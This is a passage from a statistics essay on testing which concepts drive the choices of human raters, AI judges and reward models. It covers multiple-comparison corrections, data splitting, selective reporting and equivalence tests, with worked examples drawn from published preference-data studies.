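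A public claim that a judge is biased needs FWER control, because readers will repeat the claim about one concept without the rest of the list. Holm's method is a good default, applied to every concept and judge that the claim could have been about. With thirty concepts and five judges, detecting a 56% win rate under Bonferroni requires about 1,360 informative comparisons per concept and judge. A claim that a judge is not biased needs a narrow confidence interval around 50%, because a non-significant result is not enough.

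Relabelling training data also calls for FWER control, but the developer should choose the smallest effect that would justify the change and test against that instead of 50%. Suppose responses that refuse lose 65.5% of the time, as on LMArena, and the developer will act only if the true loss rate is above 60%. With a correction for thirty concepts, showing that the rate differs from 50% takes about 160 informative comparisons, while showing that it exceeds 60% takes about 1,240.

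## Finding concepts and testing them on the same data

The corrections described so far assume that the researcher can list the tests and that the list does not depend on the judge's choices. Many studies get their concepts from the same comparisons they use to test them. This makes the p-values too small only if the search for concepts uses the judge's choices.

### Discovery with and without the choices

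A p-value treats the concept as fixed and the choices as random. If a study were repeated with the same responses but fresh choices from the judge, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) of Movva and colleagues would learn the same features, because it doesn't use the choices. Learning features this way therefore doesn't make false positives more likely, and neither does filtering out poorly described ones.

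The separation isn't quite complete, because Movva and colleagues also considered how well the features predicted choices when they set the SAE's size and decided whether to include the prompts. But they used the same settings for all seven datasets, and such coarse decisions leave little room to fit the noise in any one concept.

Other methods do use the judge's choices to find concepts, so new choices would produce different concepts. Wedgwood and colleagues tried both kinds of method, with 32 features each. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the embedding differences vary most. They used the Lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to pick the 32 most predictive features from an SAE with 128. Two other methods trained a neural network to predict the judge's choice and then extracted features from its second-to-last layer. AUC is the chance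 that a method ranks a random comparison that a given response won above a random one that it lost, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Uses choices | Features with a reliable description | AUC for GPT-5.1's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | No | 4 | 0.63 |
| SAE | No | 18 | 0.61 |
| Larger SAE, then Lasso | Yes | 7–17 | 0.63 |
| Neural network, then PCA | Yes | 0–4 | 0.81 |
| Neural network, then SAE | Yes | 4–6 | 0.81 |

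The neural network's features predict much better but are hard to describe. Some of their advantage may come from reused data. The paper describes one 80/20 split for training the network and one for measuring the AUC, without saying whether they are the same. If they differ, the network was trained on about 80% of the comparisons used to test it.

Wedgwood and colleagues calculate Δ win-rates only for the plain SAE, so their tests don't have this problem. They highlight the features on which humans and AI judges differ significantly, but an appendix shows all 18 features, so readers can see what they chose from.

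A language model that reads pairs together with their winners is also using the choices. Suppose jokes have no effect, and exactly one response in each of 400 comparisons contains a joke. The language model read 40 of these comparisons and proposed jokes as a concept because the joking response had won 28. The joking response still has an even chance of winning each of the other 360, but it needs only 192 wins among them to reach the 220 required for significance across all 400. This raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 11%. Testing only on the other 360 brings it back to 5%, but if the model has read all 400, there are no unread comparisons left to test on.

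### The ten strongest of a hundred

A researcher who finds concepts without using the choices can still spoil the test by picking the strongest effects afterwards, as in the earlier example of thirty concepts filtered by win rate. Suppose the researcher tests 100 independent concepts, none of which has an effect, keeps the ten with the smallest p-values, and tests those ten again on the same comparisons with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005.

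The second round only repeats the first, so every p-value stays the same. There is a false positive whenever any of the original 100 concepts has a p-value of 0.005 or less, and the probability of that is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Benjamini–Hochberg does no better. Its threshold for the kth smallest p-value among the ten remaining concepts is 0.05k/10, which equals 0.5k/100, so the researcher is effectively running the procedure on all 100 concepts with a target false discovery rate of 50%. At least one false positive then occurs about half the time.

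The correction has to count all 100 concepts on the researcher's list. With a threshold of 0.05/100, the chance of at least one false positive is 4.9%, and the researcher needs no new data. This works because the researcher had the list before using any of the preference choices. If a language model wrote the list after seeing which responses won, dividing by 100 is not enough.

### The comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI

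*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents ICAI, a method that uses a dataset's preference choices at nearly every step. ICAI looks for a short list of principles (a "constitution") that lets an AI judge reproduce those choices. A language model reads a pair of responses and which one was preferred, then proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite response. ICAI merges near-duplicate principles and has a language model mark which response in each pair each principle favours. It then ranks the principles by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong.

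For one dataset, the researchers wrote constitutions from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. When they reversed all the human choices, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the held-out choices with a constitution and 27% without one. The constitutions clearly captured something that carries over to new comparisons.

Findeis and colleagues also wrote constitutions for two individual users of Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), who had cast only nine and twelve votes, too few to hold any back for testing. Each constitution improved predictions of its own user's votes but not the other's, which they take as evidence that it captured individual differences. Random votes could produce the same pattern. A principle unrelated to nine random votes has a 2% chance of matching at least eight of them, so there is a 63% chance that at least one of 50 independent principles will do so. The constitutions may summarize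 the users' past votes well, but they are poor evidence of how the users will vote next.

Their search for biases is more convincing. They tried 400 principles on 1,000 comparisons, picked out suspicious ones by hand and evaluated those on about 13,000 comparisons. Choosing the "overly lengthy" response matched 57.1% of roughly 5,000 Chatbot Arena choices. If the comparisons are independent, that is ten standard errors above 50%, enough to remain significant after correcting for all 400 principles. The 5,000 may include the 500 Chatbot Arena comparisons used in the search, but those would be only a tenth of the total.

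Movva and colleagues compared ICAI with their own method on five datasets. For each method, they ran a regression with its ten strongest concepts and length, and counted how many of the concepts were significant. The last two columns of the table come from the joint regressions mentioned earlier, which include all twenty concepts.

| Dataset | SAE, own ten | ICAI, own ten | SAE, all twenty | ICAI, all twenty |
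|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 43 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

They don't mention using separate data to rank and test concepts, or correcting for multiple tests. They selected their own ten concepts for having the largest coefficients in regressions on the choices, so the test partly repeats the selection. This probably adds few false positives to the 43, because their Bonferroni-corrected tests, which cover every concept with a reliable description, find enough significant concepts in these five datasets to fill 44 of the 50 places.

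ICAI is more exposed to this problem because the choices influenced both which principles it proposed and how it ranked them. Testing on the same comparisons would therefore tend to inflate its 28 more than the SAE's 43, so reused data probably doesn't explain the gap.

The scoring also favours the SAE because Movva and colleagues rank their concepts by a coefficient that controls for length, which is close to what the final regression measures. ICAI ranks principles by agreement with the choices, without controlling for length or overlap, so a principle that favours long responses can rank highly and then fail the test. Many of its other principles are general, such as answering the question directly and specifically, and are likely to overlap.

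The counts also depend on details of the regression. Movva and colleagues ran a very similar regression on their ten strongest concepts per dataset and found 47 of 50 significant. They then asked three outside machine-learning researchers to rate those 47. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. Such ratings can't detect false positives, because a concept that reached significance by chance can be just as clear and plausible as one with a real effect.

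The comparison supports only the conclusion that, on most of these datasets, the SAE's ten strongest concepts included more distinct predictors of the choices than ICAI's ten. It doesn't show how many false positives either method produced, and it is weak evidence about other datasets. When each method's ten concepts are considered separately, the SAE leads on four datasets and ties on one, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.125 if the tie is left out. When all twenty are considered together, ICAI leads on PKU-SafeRLHF by eight to four.

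### An evolving search for reward-model biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, published in February 2026, let a language model revise its ideas as results came in. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that was then first on a standard benchmark. They wanted properties that the reward model rewards but that a stronger AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dislikes. For each of 20 topics, such as debugging Python or questions about conspiracy theories, the search ran as follows:

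1. A language model sees several responses to the same prompt, sorted by reward, and proposes properties that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The search starts with 64 such candidates.
2. Another model edits responses to add each property and change as little else as possible. The researchers measure how the edit changes the reward and how often the judge prefers the edited version.
3. The search keeps the 16 most promising candidates, and a language model that sees their results proposes four variations of each.
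4. The search repeats steps 2 and 3 on new samples of 16 or 32 prompts. After five rounds of testing, it keeps ten candidates.

This adds up to 64 + 4 × 64 = 320 candidates per topic, or 6,400 across all 20.

The finalists were then tested on prompts that the search had not used, with three different models making the edits. Each finalist had to raise the reward and lose more than half the time with the judge, both at a threshold of 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for the number of finalists in that topic. Correcting for ten finalists instead of 320 candidates is valid here because the luck that helped a candidate through the search doesn't carry over to new prompts. On the same prompts, it would have repeated the mistake in the 39% example.

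Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and harmless properties by hand, which left 17 candidates from seven topics. They tested these on a third set of prompts. For each candidate, they took the second-smallest of the three editing models' p-values and doubled it. A small result is evidence that the effect appears with at least two editing models, so one model's habits alone can't produce a small result. Ten of the 17 candidates were significant for both the reward model and the judge at a corrected threshold of 0.01.

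The appendix describes this last correction in two ways, as covering the two or three candidates within a topic and as covering all 17. The chance of any false positive is at most 1% if it covers all 17, and at most 7% if it covers each topic separately. The other seven candidates aren't necessarily false positives, because the final test was stricter than the one they had passed.

### Why the search has no clear family size

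One of the 17 candidates was putting three spaces between words. The language model first proposed spelling errors, because a sampled response happened to contain a typo. The reward model penalised those, and penalised the next idea, repeated words, even more. The language model then proposed extra spaces, which raised the reward, and then triple spaces.

If the researchers had tested triple spaces on the data that guided the search, they would have had no correct number of tests to divide by. A count of 320 includes only the candidates that the search reached, and different rewards would have led it elsewhere. Suppose the language model always proposed the same four variations of a given property. The candidates that the search could have reached would then number

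64 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 21,824.

Even that is too simple, because the model also received the earlier results and the other surviving candidates, and could have written other variations if these had been different.

The true amount of searching could also be smaller than the count. In a check with artificial biases, the language model often proposed the right property even when noise almost hid that property's effect on the reward. Its proposals seem to be based partly on prior expectations about what might matter, and a proposal made without using the scores can't overfit to them. The finished list doesn't show how much each proposal depended on the scores.

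Wang and colleagues also compared their five-round search with a three-round search and a single round, each with 320 candidates. A search with more rounds has more opportunities to follow lucky results, so the same number of candidates leads to different amounts of overfitting. Testing on held-out prompts solves this problem for all three searches, because the test is valid however the finalists were found.

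### The case for splitting the data

Political scientists met the same problem when they studied how texts affect readers. *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora* (Fong and Grimmer, 2016) introduced a method that finds influential features in one set of texts and responses and estimates their effects in another. In an experiment that applied the method to candidates' biographies, readers responded less favorably to lawyers and more favorably to candidates with military service.

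Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, give two arguments for this separation. The first is that a researcher who can keep redefining a concept will eventually overfit, finding a definition that fits the noise. The second is that without separation it isn't clear what the study estimates. In their example, four people write about an issue, and two of them, chosen at random, first receive a treatment. Two of the four would write about morals if treated and taxes if not, and the other two would write about polarization if treated and immigration if not. Four of the six possible treatment assignments produce texts on all four subjects, and the remaining two produce texts on only two. A researcher who takes the categories from the texts would therefore measure different things depending on the assignment, and could not ask how much an estimate varies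 from one assignment to the next.

The same applies when a method uses the preference labels to find concepts. If a new sample of choices would have led it to "uses formal language" instead of "tells a joke", the standard error for jokes doesn't describe the uncertainty of the whole procedure. If the method instead chooses the concept using only half the data, the usual standard error applies to that concept's win rate in the other half.

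Egami and colleagues suggest a random 50/50 split by default. The researcher can explore the discovery half freely but should settle the concepts, their descriptions and any correction for multiple tests before looking at the test half. The researcher should use the test half only once and must exclude it even from preliminary processing.

Following this rule can mean collecting new data. The 2018 preprint of their paper describes a survey experiment with 1,000 people on how to punish an illegal immigrant. After applying their categories to the test half, the researchers realised that some of the labels were wrong. Relabelling would have turned the test half into discovery data, so they ran the experiment again with another 1,000 people. This time two of them labelled the categories independently before opening the test half.

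With preference data, the researcher should split by annotator or prompt instead of by comparison. Suppose one prolific annotator hates emojis and has comparisons in both halves. The researcher will find an emoji effect in the discovery half and confirm it in the test half, because the same person's taste affects both.

### What the remedies cost

Splitting the data is wasteful when the list of concepts didn't depend on the choices. Suppose one of 100 concepts has a true win rate of 56%, the others have no effect, and each has 1,290 informative comparisons, enough for 80% power with a Bonferroni correction. If the researcher instead uses half the comparisons to pick the ten strongest concepts and the other half to test them, power falls to about 55%, because correcting for ten tests instead of 100 doesn't make up for the lost data.

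When concept discovery uses the labels, the data must be split between discovery and testing, but the split doesn't have to be equal. In a study of 113,424 consumer complaints, Egami and colleagues used 10% for discovery. Those roughly 11,000 complaints were enough to find features, and the remaining 90% gave precise estimates of the features' effects.

Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost power. The researcher finds concepts in half A and tests them in half B, then swaps the halves. With ten concepts from each half, a Bonferroni correction for twenty tests keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5%. In the example above, the power rises from 55% to about 68%. But the halves can produce different lists, so someone has to decide whether "makes a joke" and "uses a playful tone" are the same concept, preferably before seeing either result.

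Testing concepts on new comparisons leaves all the original data for finding them. Human judgements cost money, but a reward model can score new responses cheaply. The AI judge was the main expense for Wang and colleagues.

New data can also test a group of concepts indirectly. He et al. derived six possible biases from only 50 pairs scored by one reward model, including a preference for redundant elaboration and for prestigious-sounding language. They then trained three reward models to resist such cues, and all three improved on two separate bias benchmarks. This is evidence that the set was useful, but it doesn't show which of the six were real biases.

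Selective inference uses all the data for both discovery and testing, but adjusts the p-value for the selection. The p-value becomes the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong, among the datasets in which the researcher would have selected the concept. Suppose a researcher tests only concepts whose win rate is at least 2 standard errors from 50%, and the win rate for jokes is 2.4 standard errors away. If jokes had no effect, 4.6% of datasets would pass the selection and 1.6% would reach 2.4, so the p-value is 0.016/0.046, or about 0.36. A concept at 4 standard errors would still have a p-value of 0.0014. The adjustment therefore preserves most of the evidence for strong effects but leaves almost none for concepts that barely passed the selection.

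To correct the p-values of the ten strongest of 100 independent concepts, the researcher divides each by the eleventh concept's p-value, which is typically about 0.11 if no concept has an effect. A corrected p-value of 0.005 then requires an original p-value of about 0.00055, which is nearly the same as the Bonferroni threshold for all 100 concepts.

Selective inference adjusts p-values for how the hypotheses were chosen, which requires an exact description of the selection rule. Statisticians have derived these p-values for the Lasso in linear regression, where the rule can be written as a set of inequalities. No one can write down the rule by which a language model moves from one candidate concept, such as a typo, to another, such as triple spaces. Concepts found this way therefore need to be tested on comparisons that the search did not use.

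## Reporting only the significant results

A test on new comparisons can still mislead readers who see only some of the results. Suppose a paper lists three concepts, all significant at the 0.05 level. If the researcher tested five concepts, chance would produce only 0.25 false positives on average, so most of the three are probably real. If the researcher tested sixty, chance alone would produce three on average, yet the published p-values could be the same as in the first case.

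Besides leaving out non-significant tests, researchers can choose the analysis after seeing the results, present a pattern they found as one they had predicted, or treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. These faults often occur together, but they have different remedies.

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, cite a finding that 96% of first hypotheses in standard psychology articles had positive results, compared with 44% in Registered Reports, which journals accept based on a plan before the results exist. The gap suggests how common selective reporting is, but it doesn't show how much is due to unpublished failures and how much to flexible analysis. Some of the gap may also arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses.

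### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no real effect and 20 observations per group. The simulated researcher could make some choices about the analysis and reported a finding if any version was significant. The middle column of the table lists similar choices in a preference study, where the exact false-positive rates would differ.

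| Choice in the experiment | Similar choice in a preference study | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use either of two outcomes, or their average | Use votes, ratings or both | 9.5% |
| Add ten observations per group if the first test fails | Collect more votes | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or test whether it changes the effect | Control for length or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three conditions, or keep all three | Leave out one dataset | 12.6% |
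| All of these | All of these | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment that appeared to show that listening to a song can make people younger. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). The full experiment had 34 students, a third song and twelve questions, and the researchers checked for significance after about every ten participants. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

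A Bonferroni correction is little help here. Simmons and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many of these choices contributed to a given result, so there is no clear number to divide the significance threshold by. They recommend disclosure instead, including the rule for ending data collection and the results without any control variables.

Sites such as LMArena collect votes continuously, so it is tempting to keep checking the results. A researcher who tests the effect of jokes after 400 comparisons, and again after 800 if the first result isn't significant, has an 8.3% chance of a false positive. With 100 checks, the rate was 37.6% in a simulation by Patra and Jha. They describe e-values as a method that allows repeated checking. An e-value is like the balance of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is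 true. If it is true, the chance of the balance ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however often the researcher checks.

A researcher can have the same problem after running only one test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a p-value is too small if different data would have led the researcher to a different, equally reasonable analysis. Suppose jokes have no effect, half of the comparisons are in English, and the researcher expects users to enjoy humour. An effect across all users would support that expectation, and an effect only among English speakers would suggest that humour translates badly. The researcher could also explain an effect only among the other users, or a difference between the two groups. At least one of these four tests will be significant about 13% of the time, although the researcher may run only the one that looks most promising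 in the data.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study of extrasensory perception by Daryl Bem, in which 100 students guessed where pictures would appear. They guessed right 53.1% of the time for erotic pictures (p = 0.01) but did no better than chance for others. Bem and two colleagues replied that earlier research had predicted this pattern. Gelman and Loken accept that account of his motives, but think that other patterns, such as unusually bad guesses for erotic pictures, would also have fitted the theory.

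This criticism depends on what researchers would have done with data they never saw, which is hard to prove. Gelman and Loken reply that a p-value also depends on data that might have occurred. They add that the problem is minor when effects are large and measurements are precise. The problem is therefore unlikely to explain a result such as LMArena users' strong dislike of refusals, but it is a serious concern for an effect that barely passes the threshold.

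### Predictions written afterwards

Norbert Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) named another fault, "hypothesizing after the results are known", which means presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come first. This is easy to do with concepts. If joking responses win, a researcher can write in the introduction that people enjoy humour, and if they lose, that people want a direct answer. A reader will then take p = 0.016 for the result of one planned test, when it may be the smallest p-value among thirty concepts tested.

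*The Costs of HARKing* disputes the harms that Kerr lists and says it is premature to blame HARKing for low replication rates. It argues, among other things, that critics overlook peer review and public access to research materials. The objection is partly right, because a p-value depends on which tests the researcher ran and how they chose among them, not on when someone thought of an explanation. If a paper reports all thirty tests, readers can correct for them whatever the introduction claims. HARKing does most of its harm when tests go unreported, because readers then can't make that correction.

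### How the filter inflates effects

Reporting only significant results also exaggerates real effects. Suppose jokes have a true win rate of 53%, and many teams each collect 400 comparisons. At the 0.05 threshold, a team reports that jokes help only if it observes a win rate of at least 54.9%. The reported excess over 50% is therefore at least 4.9 points, or 1.6 times the true excess of 3 points. A Bonferroni correction for thirty concepts raises the minimum win rate to 57.9%, so the reported excess is at least 2.6 times the true one.

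| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.05/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest significant win rate | 54.9% | 57.9% |
| Chance of reaching it | 23% | 2.5% |
| Average win rate among significant results | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Average excess over 50%, relative to the true excess | 2.1 times | 2.9 times |
| Share of their ordinary 95% intervals that contain 53% | 89% | 0% |

Correction reduces false positives, but it inflates the reported effects further because only the most extreme estimates pass the stricter threshold. When a win rate passes, its ordinary 95% interval always misses the true value. The wider Bonferroni intervals contain the true value about 96% of the time, so researchers who correct their p-values should also correct their intervals.

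Combining published studies doesn't correct the exaggeration if studies without significant results are missing. Ten studies significant at the 0.05 threshold would average about 56.3%, with an interval of roughly 55% to 58%, which is narrow but excludes the true win rate. Larger studies reduce the exaggeration to an average of only about 9% with 4,400 comparisons, enough for 80% power after correction for thirty tests.

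When power is very low, even the direction of a significant effect is unreliable. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a calculation by Gelman and Carlin for a study with 6% power, in which significant estimates are on average 9.7 times too large and 24% of them have the wrong sign. A study of 400 comparisons has about 6% power when the true win rate is 50.6%.

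Medical trials show a milder form of this inflation. Patra and Jha describe an analysis of 23,551 trials, which estimated that 95% intervals contain the true effect only about 90% of the time when the p-value is between 0.001 and 0.05.

Picking the largest estimate has a similar effect to picking the significant ones. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied this on language model leaderboards. On a programming benchmark with 173 models and 500 tasks, they estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' score of 79.2%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points.

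Their method repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks, finds the winner on that set, and measures how far its score there exceeds its score on all the tasks. It then scales the average excess down to the size of the full benchmark. When they chose the winner on half of the tasks and checked its score on the other half across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment cut the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. A researcher could adjust the measured effect of the strongest of thirty concepts in much the same way.

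### Eighteen concepts and four sets of choices

The March 2026 study of AI judges by Wedgwood and colleagues shows how displaying only selected results can affect what readers conclude. It estimates a Δ win-rate for each of 18 concepts in four sets of choices, one by humans and three by AI models. This gives 72 estimates, each with a 90% bootstrap interval. If the intervals work as intended, about seven of them will miss their true values on average. When the true Δ is zero, a miss makes a concept look influential when it isn't.

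Because the main figure shows only concepts on which humans and AI judges differ, the gaps in it are likely too large on average. The full figure in the appendix avoids this problem.

The paper describes a Bonferroni correction for checking whether each description fits its feature, but doesn't describe one for the Δ win-rates. It also doesn't describe any test of the differences between judges, although those differences are its main findings.

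### A difference between judges needs its own test

Two judges don't necessarily differ just because a concept is significant for one and not for the other. Suppose a human and an AI model judge the same 400 comparisons, each between a response with jokes and one without. The human prefers the joking response 224 times (p = 0.016) and the model prefers it 216 times (p = 0.11). Only the human's preference is significant, but the gap between them is only eight wins.

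To test the gap, we can use McNemar's test, which uses only the comparisons where the human and the model disagree. Say they disagree on 120, with the human choosing the joke in 64 and the model in 56. If they liked jokes equally, each would be equally likely to be the one who chose the joke, so the test is another coin-toss calculation, with z = (64 − 56)/√120 = 0.73 and p ≈ 0.47. This is no evidence that the two judges differ in how much they like jokes.

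The opposite mistake is to conclude that judges agree because their intervals overlap. Suppose the human chooses the joke 224 times and the model 200 times, with 95% intervals of 51% to 61% and 45% to 55%. If they disagree on only 40 comparisons, the human chose the joke in 32 of those and the model chose it in the other eight, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002. A test that treated the two sets of choices as independent would give 0.09. *mimeo* (2026) also compares AI judges on shared pairs, and accounts for the pairing by randomly swapping the judges' labels within each pair 20,000 times.

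For Δ win-rates, the researcher can bootstrap the difference between judges, using the same resampled pairs for each. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, the average feature is active in an eighth of the 27,734 pairs, or about 3,470, and humans and AI judges disagree on about 30% of pairs. The difference between two Δ win-rates would therefore have a standard error of roughly 2√(0.3/3,470), or 1.9 percentage points. With 18 concepts and three AI judges, there are 54 tests, so the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0009.

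| Reported difference | Size | Approximate p-value | Passes for 54 tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans look more favourably than AI judges on responses about personal growth rather than emotions | at least 7 points | 0.0002 or less | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 look less favourably than humans on responses that fulfil harmful requests | about 6 points | 0.001 | Just misses |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks less favourably than humans on responses that fulfil sensitive requests | about 4 points | 0.03 | No |

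These p-values would be larger for a rarer feature and smaller for a more common one. The two differences about refusals can be judged somewhat more leniently, because earlier research found that AI judges favour refusals more than humans do. The new and more surprising differences have no such support, so they should pass the stricter threshold.

Sun and colleagues used a paired method to compare DSArena's users with three AI judges on 500 pairs of data analyses. Users chose the analysis with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the AI judges, a gap of 13.0 points (95% interval 6.5 to 19.6). For more pages, the gap was 11.3 points (4.9 to 18.3). These intervals imply p-values of about 0.0001 and 0.001, so both gaps would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the nine features. The AI judges chose the analysis with more tool calls more often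 than users did, by 7.3 points. If that estimate is about as precise as the other two, its p-value is around 0.03, and it would not be significant after the correction.

### Significant but small

In the data of Wedgwood and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash preferred the second response slightly, choosing it 52.1% of the time, with a p-value of 5.82 × 10⁻¹⁰. (This p-value fits about 22,500 judgements rather than 27,734, so the test may have left some out.) The p-value is so small mostly because there is so much data. The 95% interval runs from about 51.4% to 52.8%, so the preference is almost certainly real but small.

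A 2.1-point bias is nearly harmless when the order is random, but it could decide the winner between two nearly equal models if one of them always came second.

### When "not significant" means "no effect"

*Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways to reduce bias in AI judges, states that its non-significant differences mean "no evidence of effect at n=400" rather than "no effect".

To claim that an effect is absent, a researcher has to show that any remaining effect is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one against each end of the margin. At the 0.05 level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

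Suppose jokes win exactly 200 of 400 comparisons, and the researcher considers any win rate within 3 points of 50% negligible. The 90% interval runs from about 46% to 54%, which is wider than the negligible range of 47% to 53%, so even a tie doesn't show that the effect of jokes is negligible. Even if the true win rate were exactly 50%, it would take about 2,400 comparisons to have an 80% chance of showing that. Gemini 3 Flash's position preference is highly significant but negligible by this standard, because its 90% interval of about 51.6% to 52.6% lies entirely within the negligible range.

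*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used this method to check whether two versions of a text were equally good. Three annotators rated each of 250 pairs on a five-point scale, where 3 meant equal quality. None of eight ordinary tests found a significant difference. This didn't prove equality, so the researchers also tested whether each average rating was within 0.30 of 3, a margin they had set in advance, and all eight averages passed.

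Researchers have to set the margin before seeing the data, because afterward they can always find one wide enough to contain the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from the data, but it treats them as limits on how large an effect could be and reports one result, with a margin of ±0.427, as inconclusive.

A margin can also help show that an effect is large enough to matter, as in the earlier relabelling example. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much AI judges' answers depend on the wording of the prompt, argues that two prompts almost never have exactly the same effect, so rejecting a difference of zero mainly shows that the study was large. It therefore tests whether the difference exceeds 0.02. All four contrasts pass if the analysis treats the judges as independent, but only two pass if it groups them by the company that made them.

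### What a full report contains

A full report of a concept study would include:

- every concept tested, whether or not it was significant, and the number dropped before testing, with the reason;
- for each concept, the number of comparisons in which the responses differ on it, and its effect with an interval, both with and without the control for length;
- the number of tests in the family, with unadjusted and adjusted p-values;
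- a paired test for every claimed difference between judges;
- a margin and an equivalence test for every claimed absence of an effect;
- the rules for ties, exclusions and ending data collection, and any changes to them after the researcher saw results.

The entry for jokes could read "400 informative comparisons, win rate 56%, 95% interval 51% to 61% (48% to 64% corrected for thirty concepts), p = 0.016, Bonferroni-adjusted p = 0.49." This fits on one line of a table, and readers can see that the evidence is weak.

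Preregistration means publicly recording the plan before collecting the data, so that readers can check that the researcher didn't choose the rules after seeing the results. A researcher who uses software to discover concepts can't name them in advance, but can specify the discovery method, the filter for poor descriptions, the regression and the multiple-comparison correction.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, give a good example of reporting against a plan. They had five AI judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons from LMArena and measured how closely each judge's ranking of nine chatbots matched the human ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They had predicted a median above 0.8, but the median was 0.67, with individual judges ranging from 0.17 to 0.89, and they report that the prediction failed.

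They had also predicted that a conclusion would match the human votes more often if two judges from different companies agreed on it. The improvement was significant after a Holm correction (p = 0.002), but they explain that all of it came from filtering out one poor judge's mistakes. They disclose that they dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, and they label the analyses they had not planned.

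A registered plan can also contain a mistake. *mimeo* registered a test that would have counted two judges' ratings of the same 112 pairs as 224 independent observations. The paper disclosed the error, left out the test, and instead reported an average over the two judges with an interval.

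## What a significant concept effect does and does not show

If a researcher reports every test and corrects for all of them, a concept effect that is still significant is unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect may come from a property other than the one the concept is named after, from errors in labelling the concept, or from something else the judges cared about that tends to occur with the concept.

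### Does the name fit?

Movva and colleagues had a language model read five pairs from the top 5% of a feature's values and name the concept. They repeated this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions per feature. For each description, a second language model read 300 other pairs in which the feature was nonzero and marked each pair +1 if the description fitted response A better, −1 if it fitted response B better and 0 if it fitted neither. The description's fidelity, or how well it matches the feature, is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. The researchers kept the candidate with the highest fidelity, and dropped the feature if that correlation was not significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of features.

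With 32 features and 300 pairs, a correlation of 0.18 is enough to pass. If the feature were equally strong in every pair and the language model always chose a side, the description would point to the correct response 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A description that applied to only ten of the 300 pairs would also pass if it pointed to the correct response in all ten.

The correction doesn't count the five attempts per feature. If all 160 descriptions were independent and unrelated to their features, at least one would pass about 12% of the time. Correcting for all 160 attempts would raise the required correlation only to 0.21, so the larger problem is that the test rules out only a correlation of zero. Keeping the best of five also inflates the winner's score. Five equally good descriptions with a true fidelity of 0.30 would produce a best score of about 0.36 on average.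 Scoring the winner on a fresh set of 300 pairs would remove this inflation.

Most descriptions probably fit much better than the minimum, since Movva and colleagues say that most features received high-fidelity descriptions. But their tables of concepts don't list the correlations, so readers can't tell whether a given description has a fidelity of 0.2 or 0.8. Some of the names are clearly incomplete. On Reddit, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" has a Δ win-rate of +29 points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" has one of −10. These features must respond to different things, but the names don't show how they differ.

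An imprecise feature name is riskier with Δ win-rate because the metric weights all pairs with a nonzero feature value equally. A description based on the strongest 5% of pairs may fit the weaker ones badly, yet the weaker pairs account for most of the estimate. Movva and colleagues recommend reading pairs across the whole range of a feature's values before relying on its name.

They also checked the names against the reasons some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. In 60% of 5,000 comparisons, the annotator's reason matched at least one of the four features active in that pair, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. This is good evidence that the names as a group describe things annotators notice, but weaker evidence about any single name. A match also counted even if the annotator liked something that the feature's effect suggests annotators dislike.

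### Errors in labelling a concept

Researchers can avoid relying on the feature by having a language model label the named concept directly, as Movva and colleagues did to compare datasets. How the labeller's mistakes affect the estimate then depends on whether they are related to the judge's choices.

Random labelling mistakes shrink the measured effect. If jokes have a true win rate of 56% and the labeller picks the wrong response as the joking one in 10% of pairs, the measured win rate is 0.9 × 56% + 0.1 × 44% = 54.8%. Detecting the smaller effect with 80% power takes about 850 comparisons instead of 540.

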